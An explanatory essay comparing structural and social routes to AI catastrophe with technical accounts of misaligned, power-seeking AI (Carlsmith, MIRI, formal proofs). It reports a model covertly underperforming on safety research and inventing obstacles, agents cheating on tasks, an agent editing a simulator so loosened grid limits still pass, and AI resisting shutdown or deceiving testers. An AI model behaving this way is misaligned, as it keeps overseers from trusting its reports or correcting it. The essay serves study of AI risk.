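# Social and power-concentration pathways to AI catastrophe, compared with technical accounts of failure

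## Technical and social explanations of AI catastrophe

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about where the decisive failure would lie. Some expect a technical failure, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. Others expect a social failure, in which people and institutions adopt AI because it is profitable and come to depend on it, and the combined result harms nearly everyone even though every system works as designed. Technical failures call for better engineering, while problems with incentives or the distribution of power call for laws, treaties or changes in ownership, so solving one kind of problem may not solve the other.

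The worst outcome considered here is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls an event "catastrophic" if it strikes roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves the survivors able to rebuild, as the Black Death did. It reserves "existential" for events after which humanity can never regain its full potential. A world dictatorship that no one could ever remove would therefore be existential, even if it killed nobody.

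### One outcome, explained twice

In technical accounts of AI catastrophe, the decisive failure is misalignment, meaning that an AI system's goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. In social accounts, the decisive failure lies in incentives, institutions or the distribution of power, and it would occur even if every AI system were aligned.

Suppose that decades from now AI systems run the ports, banks, ministries and armies of every large country. Suppose also that most people dislike the results, and that neither they nor their descendants can ever change them.

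A technical explanation might be that AI systems acquired unintended goals during training, behaved well in tests, and then blocked every attempt to correct them or switch them off once engineers had connected them to enough of the world's infrastructure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is of this kind.

In the social explanation, the AI systems follow their operators' instructions. Banks and port authorities adopt them because competitors have cut costs by doing so. The staff who could do the work by hand retire, and nobody trains successors. The few companies and officials who direct the systems become powerful enough to defeat any law that would weaken their control. Theories of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, describe this kind of process.

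The technical and social explanations differ on whether the machines would stop if the people in charge ordered them to. In the technical explanation they would not, whereas in the social explanation they would, but nobody with the authority to give the order wants to give it.

A real catastrophe could easily have both technical and social causes. For example, engineers might find that a system is misaligned and ask for six more months of testing, but their company might release it anyway because a rival is about to release its own. Calling either the misalignment or the competition decisive would then be a judgement about which one people could have prevented.

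Academic writing on AI catastrophe tends to focus on the technology more than on social causes. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found few that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They searched only journals and proceedings indexed in two databases. Much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, so the imbalance may be smaller there.

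### Accidents, misuse and structure

For years analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. People then tend to think of remedies such as more careful engineering or better policing.

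"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" proposes adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation in turn shapes what they do with the technology. This perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off. It also gives the example of European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which on one prominent reading helped to start and widen the war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if that reading is right, trains that ran exactly as intended contributed to the disaster.

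AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Better sensors and data analysis might let one state track and destroy another's missile submarines. The threatened state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself, and the resulting war could occur without any autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it is.

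Social circumstances also influence how machines behave. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

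People dispute whether the crash was an "accident". Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, said that it could be described as one that also had structural causes. A reader replied that the engineers must have known they were making the car less safe. Another comment borrowed a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. Disabling a brake to look good is much more culpable than a true accident. Clarke and Whittlestone's main point doesn't depend on how the crash is classified. They treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a third category alongside accident and misuse, so they think it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is "structural". One can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

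In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger called the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, like climate change. He pointed out that even the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading exponent of the technical account, depend on races between developers and on teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. Krueger also warned that "structural" does not mean "not caused by out-of-control AI". A structural risk can therefore end in a misaligned machine, and only some structural risks fit the social account as defined above. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes one route that mixes social and technical causes. Following the pattern of three earlier technological disasters, an AI company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure without anyone being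 negligent or malicious.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) is the most elaborate extension of the scheme. It sorts structural risks by where the chain of causes begins. An "antecedent structural cause" begins in society, as when a developer releases an untested model because a competitor is close behind. An "antecedent AI system cause" begins in the technology, as when AI enables people without specialist skills to design a biological weapon. In a "deleterious feedback loop", cause and effect reinforce each other. For example, mistrust between the United States and China led to American restrictions on advanced chips, which encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip-making, giving both sides more reason for mistrust. In Kilian's account, trust, power and incentives drive all of these risks and operate at every level from the individual to the world.

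Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes a feedback loop in more detail. Officials and managers turn to language models for advice because their problems are so uncertain, and the same uncertainty hides the models' mistakes. Because the mistakes go unnoticed, users trust the models more and check them less, and other organisations copy what looks like success. Pilditch bases this argument on a causal diagram, not on measurements of how organisations behave. His doubts about the models' competence date from 2024 and may not apply to newer models, but the loop requires only that users cannot tell good advice from bad.

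Kilian concedes that sorting causes this way is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. Almost any harm from AI will fit at least one of his categories, so the classification cannot show which harms are likely. It is more useful for finding places to intervene.

### A dynamic in four parts

Many social accounts of AI catastrophe follow the same sequence. Early adopters of AI benefit, while society as a whole bears the harm. Giving up the technology then becomes hard, and those who gained from it use their power to keep things as they are. Social scientists explained each of these steps decades ago, in separate literatures.

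Platt (1973), in *Social Traps*, compared such situations to a fish trap because people, or whole societies, set off in a direction that later proves unpleasant or lethal and see no easy way back. He built on the behaviourist finding that quick, personal consequences shape behaviour more than slow, shared ones. A trap exists wherever the two conflict, as they do for a smoker, and people can be caught in one without being stupid or greedy.

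*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is the classic account of the collective harm. A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole profit, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Economists call the part of the damage that falls on others an externality. *Social Dilemmas* (1980), a review by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, gives a more ordinary example. During pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, each resident was better off driving than cycling whatever the neighbours did, and all of them breathed worse air as a result. A choice that is best whatever others do is called a dominant strategy.

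Platt thought that Hardin had made his cattle owners "a good deal more stupid than they actually were". Communities routinely ration scarce things by licence, lottery, auction or hunting season. They need an authority to run the rationing, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that no such authority with general legitimacy exists between states.

Hardin's herdsman could still sell a cow tomorrow, so his case doesn't explain why exit gets harder with time. Explaining that requires increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it.

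His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer, one preferring A and the other B, who arrive in random order. A buyer's payoff is a fixed personal liking for the technology plus a bonus for each earlier adopter. Suppose the buyers who prefer B like it better by 5 units, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5. Once A leads by more than ten adopters, its larger bonus outweighs that preference, and every later buyer chooses A. The market is then in lock-in, a state that is hard to leave even when most of those in it would prefer another. Small subsidies can no longer change the outcome, and the winner may be the worse technology in the long run.

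Nobody steers the outcome in Arthur's model, because he assumes that nobody owns the technologies or can manipulate their terms. Politics is different, according to Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. He defines path dependence narrowly, as a process in which each step along a path makes it harder to switch to an alternative that was once plausible. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw moves one colour's share from a half to two thirds, but by the thousandth draw the share barely changes. Pierson expects politics to be especially prone to such processes, partly because institutions resist change and partly because those who hold political authority can use it to widen their advantage over everyone else. Lock-in need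 not be bad. Platt observed that a working society relies on thousands of locked-in patterns to deliver food and goods.

### The dynamic in numbers

Suppose each of 100 actors, who may be firms, states or people, gains 10 by adopting some technology but causes each of the other 99 to lose 0.2.

| Number who adopt | Each adopter | Each non-adopter | All 100 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
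| 1 | 10 | −0.2 | −9.8 |
| 51 | 0 | −10.2 | −499.8 |
| 99 | −9.6 | −19.8 | −970.2 |
| 100 | −9.8 | – | −980 |

The first adopter gains 10 and has little reason to notice that the other 99 actors have lost a total of 19.8. However many others have adopted, an actor is better off by 10 if it adopts too, so adoption is a dominant strategy. Once all have adopted, each gains 10 but loses 0.2 for each of the other 99 adopters, a net loss of 9.8. An actor that then quits alone gives up the 10 and still bears the harm from the other 99, so its net loss grows to 19.8.

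If everyone left together, each actor would return to zero, minus the cost of switching. At a switching cost of 5, each would end at −5, which is better than −9.8. At a cost of 10, each would end at −10, so even a perfectly organised group would stay. A joint exit is therefore worthwhile only if switching costs each actor less than 9.8. If the losses from staying recur every year, they add up to 98 each over ten years, and a group that looks that far ahead would accept a much higher switching cost. An authority able to charge every adopter more than 10 could prevent the whole process.

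Entrenchment requires another party, since by the last row none of the hundred adopters is ahead. If a company sells the technology for a fee of 1, already deducted from each adopter's gain, it takes in 100 at full adoption and would lose all of that in a joint exit. It therefore has a reason to spend money raising the cost of switching from 5 to 10, through incompatible formats, long contracts or lobbying against the authority that might levy the charge.

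### The tomato harvester

The mechanical tomato harvester, a machine with no intelligence, provides a historical comparison. Engineers at the University of California, Davis, developed it in the 1950s. It was very productive, but so expensive that only growers with plenty of capital could buy it. The political theorist Langdon Winner made it a central example in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* cites Winner's figures that California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, a fall of 85 per cent, and that some 32,000 jobs disappeared. These before-and-after counts cannot separate the harvester's effect from that of other changes in farming over the same years.

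Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, compares AI to the harvester, which did just what its designers wanted. He expects AI that "works as intended" to erode liberal democracy by concentrating capital, without any malfunction or malicious user.

Of the four parts, the reward for early adoption is the clearest in this case. Growers who could afford the machine prospered, and the rest could not compete. Costly exit is also plausible, since a grower who went back to picking by hand would have faced the same competition that drove the others out. Winner argues more generally that early choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. The evidence for entrenchment is weaker. Winner wrote of "deeply entrenched patterns" of political and economic power, but the figures show only that the industry became concentrated, not that the surviving 600 growers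 used their position to block alternatives.

The tomato case lacks collective harm, at least in the strict sense of the numerical example. Farm workers and small growers lost, while the growers who kept their farms and bought the machine came out ahead. In Hardin's pasture, every herdsman ends up poorer and would gain from a general agreement to stop, but the large tomato growers had no such reason to want one.

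## A misaligned AI that takes control

The technical account of AI catastrophe concerns machines that people might be unable to switch off, because the machines would foresee the attempt and plan around it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a leading version of this account. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He chose 2070 as the deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to find out within their lifetimes who was right.

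### Six premises

The argument applies only to AI systems with three properties. First, they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Second, they make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Third, that model is good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, made plans but lacked the third property because it modeled only the game.

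| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not seek it | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
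| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith is fairly confident of the second premise because planning is so useful. Selling products, running experiments and winning elections all involve long chains of decisions, and people want help with them. He doubts it mainly because collections of narrower programs might do the same work. People have often argued that a machine would need some human ability to perform a task, and he thinks their record is poor.

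He gives the third premise only 40 per cent because it concerns the situations that a system will actually meet. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation. Engineers select AI systems for good behaviour in tests without knowing what objectives produce it, and a system with long-term aims would have a reason to behave well until its release, a problem that doesn't arise with bridges or aircraft. But developers can limit a system's abilities, watch it closely and control where they use it, so a flawed system might never meet a situation in which it would seek power.

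The damage in the fourth premise is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith would expect "warning shots" before damage on that scale, such as a weaker system that lies to its developers or tries to escape from a test environment. These would prompt a response, which is one reason he gives this premise a probability of only 65 per cent. But developers who penalise a model for lying may end up with one that avoids only the lies they can detect. The fifth premise is uncertain because a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of the end of human control.

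The six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. The probability for the first premise is a forecast made in 2021. If a reader now takes that premise as certain and leaves the other five unchanged, the result is about 8 per cent.

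The method itself may make the estimate too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what must go right for the world to become safe. The second question can lead to a much higher estimate. If safety takes five separate successes, each 80 per cent likely, the chance of failure is 67 per cent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made a similar complaint. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, since some could happen without all six premises being true. He also leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

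### Why power helps with almost any goal

The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so capable planners with very different goals will tend to seek it. Suppose an AI system's only aim is to deliver parcels quickly. More money, vehicles and computing power would help. If someone switches the system off or changes its aim, the parcels will arrive late or not at all, so it has a reason to prevent either, even without a survival instinct or a wish to dominate anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

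Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide and seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get over the barricade with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp away first. The experiment shows that agents can learn to seize resources without any direct reward for it. But the designers did nothing to discourage this, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents whose training punishes it.

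An AI can also behave in unintended ways without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. That could do serious harm, but the system does not try to take over more computers or stop engineers from correcting it. Carlsmith hopes ordinary training will produce planners like this, which never consider grabbing power. But he finds it a "delicate dance", because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help and yet ignore this every time.

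A common objection is that most people are intelligent and make plans but are not especially hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI far more capable than the people around it might have many opportunities to gain power that easily.

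### MIRI's shorter argument

MIRI's *The Problem* (August 2025) reaches a much more alarming conclusion in fewer steps. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In Go, programs went within about a year from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. MIRI also argues that a system that reliably finishes long projects in an unpredictable world must keep finding ways around obstacles, including people who want to change its goal or shut it down. In MIRI's view, developers cannot choose that goal. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, but people like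 sweet and fatty food and invented junk food to get more of it. MIRI expects training to likewise produce goals that only roughly match what the developers rewarded. It argues that a superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity in any conflict and would use land, energy and materials in ways that leave people unable to survive. MIRI therefore calls on governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to align it.

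MIRI takes little reassurance from good behaviour in today's models, because a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. The essay compares such a system to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer. The tiger has learned the consequences of certain actions, but it doesn't value the trainer's life as the trainer does.

Much of the dispute is about whether developers could learn from their mistakes. MIRI thinks they must succeed on the "first critical try", because a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. In the comments on *The Problem*, one participant compared this to raising a dragon inside a city. However slowly the dragon grows, its keepers must take what they learned from a harmless baby and apply it correctly the first time to an adult that can burn the city down. Another participant replied that lessons from one setting often hold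 in another. They said a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who expects safety methods to fail needs to name the particular change that would cause the failure.

The most likely candidate is deception. If AI systems were already hiding their intentions while they were too weak to take over, developers' tests would be falsely reassuring, and more years of testing would help less than expected. If they were not, a slow transition could help a great deal. One participant in the discussion estimated that three years with roughly human-level AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely. Carlsmith's argument, unlike much of MIRI's essay, does not rely on a sudden jump in ability.

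### A proof about nearly correct goals

An AI's goals could be very close to what people want and still lead to disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised case. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states. People value each state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best, and the AI has its own values on the same scale. Training cannot make the two sets of values identical, but it guarantees that they differ on at most a fraction β of the states.

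The AI then optimises the world. As its power grows, the states it values most become more likely, until they have almost all the probability. Its values count as catastrophic if this process lowers the expected value for people to that of the worst state, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation.

The theorem assumes that people do not value all states equally and that they consider no state perfect, so every value is below 1. Under these assumptions, catastrophic values can meet the researchers' standard if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. If β is smaller, the AI cannot differ from people about even one state, so its values are exactly theirs. Otherwise, the AI can differ about at least one state, and it could assign a 1 to the state people like least. No other state would score as high, so a sufficiently powerful AI would bring about the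 worst one.

The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches and an AI chooses the settings.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three settings out of four, so it passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of them. One possible optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each setting by *e* to the power *kv*, where *v* is the value the AI assigns to that setting and *k* is the AI's power, then rescales the results to add up to one. If all four settings start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent at *k* = 0, 31 per cent at *k* = 1, 70 per cent at *k* = 10 and 99 per cent at *k* = 50. The expected value to people falls from 0.5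 at *k* = 0 to 0.26 at *k* = 10, whereas an AI with people's own values would have raised it to 0.87 at the same power.

With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and training would have to rule out even a single mistake. The outlook improves if people consider some states perfect. To be catastrophic, the AI's values must then be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one, or the AI might settle on a perfect state instead. If a tenth of all states were perfect, catastrophic values would have to be wrong about slightly more than a tenth of them all. This version of the theorem requires that people use at least three different values.

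The theorem proves that catastrophic values can pass the test but gives no probability that training would produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a related model they expect the most natural outcomes of a strict test to be well aligned. The AI they model also pursues one fixed scale of values without limit. They recommend exploring a design called a "quantilizer", which would avoid this by picking an action from the best few per cent instead of always taking the best one.

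Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to a claim about likelihood in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider AI systems that are rewarded only for outcomes, not for how they achieve them. Under the paper's assumptions, a highly capable system of this kind stays safe only if its reward carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes.

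The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who knows that one blackout was bad can guess that the next will be too. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. A more hopeful result shows that an AI with an imperfect reward can do better than the starting point if its designers restrict its abilities enough. Restriction helps because the danger comes from competence, and an agent with little ability could hardly damage the grid.

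### Evidence from current models

Frontier models already do things that their makers did not intend. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. Employees had noticed the model dropping solutions that worked and making up obstacles. Researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the capabilities description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed practically no difference. Astra's gap widened during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, and OpenAI could not establish exactly why. Its monitoring systems missed most of the behaviour.

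This supports the technical account in two respects, because the behaviour grew during training although nobody had asked for it, and it was hard to detect. The evidence for a dangerous goal is much weaker. The poor work coincided with signs of ethical doubt, and some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, gave grounds for doubt. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. Bad safety research could in theory make later systems harder to correct, but an objection to the tasks explains these results at least as well as a plan to do that.

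A second set of results concerns cheating, in which an agent gets credit for a task in a way its users would reject. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Cheating can also spread from one agent to another.

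These models cheat at such different rates that it is hard to argue that current methods always produce models that cheat. Some of the strongest models available have the lowest rates, though one would expect the opposite if cheating simply rose with ability. But Carlsmith predicted that more capable systems would make fewer visible mistakes whether or not their goals had improved, because they can better judge what people will notice. A low rate could therefore reflect better goals or just better judgment about what gets noticed. It is also a poor guide to other kinds of misconduct, since the model with the lowest rate is closely related to the one that did worse work on safety research without admitting it.

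Neither result measures whether a model would take control if it could. MIRI argues that no safe test could measure this, just as watching a candidate play a board game wouldn't reveal whether they would abuse high office. If that is right, results like these can show that developers fail to give models the goals they want, but not what a model would do if it had enough power to resist its developers.

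### From misalignment to takeover

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue power, because agents have several goals at once. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people also want a salary without wanting to rule the world, and an agent that pursues some power may likewise want far less than it would take to permanently disempower humanity.

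Ordinary misalignment is therefore not enough to support the conclusion. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that the gain outweighs it. Thorstad finds no good evidence that training will go this badly wrong. The familiar examples come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also examines mathematical theorems about power-seeking, mainly one by Alexander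 Turner and colleagues from 2021, and concludes that they do not establish that training will produce such severe misalignment.

The GPT-4o example is the weakest part of this case. It shows that a model understands why the plan is wrong, but MIRI already accepts that a capable AI would understand ethics and argues that understanding does not guarantee caring. OpenAI's study of Astra shows that a model can fall short of what its users want without telling them. The railway proof also offers MIRI some support, because one wrong value among many was enough. But the proof assumes an AI that optimises a single scale without restraint, and Thorstad can fairly answer that an agent with scruples would not do this.

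A better reply is that no single AI has to seek control of the world. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about the combined effect of many systems. Thousands of them might each seek only a little more money, access or freedom from oversight than their owners intended, and together they could still cause people to lose control. For that to happen, people would have to keep failing, over a long period, to correct the systems one by one. Thorstad's objection therefore counts heavily against MIRI's 90 per cent estimate, which depends on takeover being the normal result of misalignment. It counts less against an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, which leaves room for the possibility that most misaligned systems never go that far.

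### Why people would deploy a risky system

If a technology is hard to make safe, people may not use it. Carlsmith points out that if aircraft crashed all the time, airports would be empty and few more people would die. Companies also have strong reasons to avoid disasters. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. So the technical account needs an explanation of why anyone would release an AI that might seek power.

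Part of his answer is that developers will make mistakes, especially if the AI deceives them. But he also expects some to go ahead when they know or strongly suspect the danger. A system that will cause trouble in five years can earn a lot of money before then. Its owners may expect to contain any failure, or believe that if they hold back, someone less careful will release a similar system. Above all, they would collect the profit and prestige, while everyone, including future generations, would bear the risk. They have the same incentive as Hardin's herdsman, and each release may add so little to the total danger that even a developer who fears for their own life sees little reason not to proceed.

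Competition makes this worse. Safety work takes time away from making a system more capable, so a cautious developer may cut its testing to keep up, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same (researchers have built formal models of such races). If the cautious developer refuses, the most powerful systems may end up with the least responsible owners. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be reckless or overconfident.

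Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* compares building advanced AI to building "a second advanced species". The original report illustrates this with chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment, but they have no loyalty to people and would seize power if they stood to gain from it. They are kept in a secure laboratory at first, but this becomes very hard to justify when a pandemic breaks out or a rival country starts asking its own chimpanzees for military advice.

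The second of the six premises is entirely about incentives, and the next three depend partly on what developers, customers and governments decide to do. If inspections and liability law halved the probability of the fourth premise, the overall probability would fall from about 5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, even if alignment remained just as difficult. Drug companies also profit from being first to market, yet competition has not driven down their safety standards, and Carlsmith suggests that regulation, legal liability and market forces may be the reason. He is pessimistic about countries agreeing on similar measures for AI, given how they have handled climate change.

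## Social media and daily reliance on AI assistants

A product can do what its makers intend and still leave many of its users worse off. Social media is the best-measured example. TikTok and Instagram work as designed and nobody has to open an account, yet many users would prefer that the apps did not exist. It is harder to say whether AI assistants could lead to a similar result, because researchers have measured only parts of the process.

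### The price of leaving alone and of leaving together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues put a price on this by studying American college students in the summer of 2023. Their final sample had 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and a separate group had 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users. The students came from 365 universities, their average age was 21, and about two thirds were women.

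The researchers first asked student users how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They raised or lowered their offer after each answer until they knew the student's price to within $20. To encourage honesty, they explained that a computer would later draw a random offer for one student at each university. If the offer was above the student's price, the student would deactivate the account and receive the full offer. If it was below, the student would keep the account and get nothing. Overstating the price therefore couldn't raise the payment and might make the student miss an offer worth accepting.

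TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. About nine in ten wanted some payment. Economists would normally treat these amounts as a measure of the benefit people get from a product.

Students were then asked to suppose that one of them, picked at random, could decide whether all participating students at the university, including the one deciding, would deactivate their accounts. On average, TikTok users were willing to pay $24 to make that happen, and Instagram users $6. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something. Non-users would pay more, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram on average, though the Instagram figure is based on only 25 people.

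The answers differ in sign because they compare the app with different alternatives. A student who leaves alone misses what friends are still doing on the app, but has much less to miss if everyone else leaves too. If a campus without the app has a value of zero, the averages imply the following values for a user.

| Situation on campus | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
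| Others use it, and so does the student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Others use it, but the student does not | −$79 | −$53 |

For a user, staying on TikTok is worth $55 more than being the only one to leave, but $24 less than having no TikTok at all. The hundred adopters in the earlier numerical example were in the same position. Users who wanted an app gone most often said they still used it for fear of missing out (40 per cent for TikTok and 76 per cent for Instagram).

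*Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), describes how people get drawn into such a trap. The first people to join usually like the app for its own sake, since so few others are on it that they would miss little by staying off. As more people join, staying off gets worse, and eventually people sign up who would have been happier if the app had never existed. A company can then win customers by making things unpleasant for people who don't use its product. The researchers' example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so that everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't own an iPhone.

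Leaving together may be harder than it sounds. The researchers also asked users how much they would need to be paid to leave if all the other participating students had been offered money to do so. The amount fell, but only to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Students apparently like having the app when few others at their college do, so after a joint exit each of them would be tempted to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore doubt that helping people to coordinate would be enough. However, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people value other social apps much more if a ban removes everyone from TikTok than if they leave alone. That makes a collective exit less of a loss, but it also suggests that some people who left one network would soon join another.

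### How far to trust the figures

The largest weakness is the sample. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the apps more, so the averages are weak evidence about students in general. But the trap also exists among those who refused. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed.

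Students may also have doubted that a mass deactivation would happen. The researchers promised one only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students, which they never did, and they admit that this came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching the target at 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely wanted the app gone at least as much. A third concern is that the question about quitting alone did not allow negative answers, while the question about everyone quitting did. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers assumed that everyone who wanted no payment to quit alone valued the app at minus $210. The averages stayed positive, at $38 and $19.

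A comparison with map apps helps to rule out a general dislike of phones or technology companies as an explanation. With the same method, students placed a large positive value on the existence of map apps, and only 5 per cent wanted a world without them.

The estimated size of the trap still depends on which question users are asked. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60 per cent would pay for a four-week break. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent would prefer a world without Instagram and 46 per cent would pay for the break. A four-week break on one campus during the summer holidays is very different from permanent abolition, so the dollar amounts are best read as evidence that the trap exists and affects a sizeable share of users.

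### From feeds to assistants

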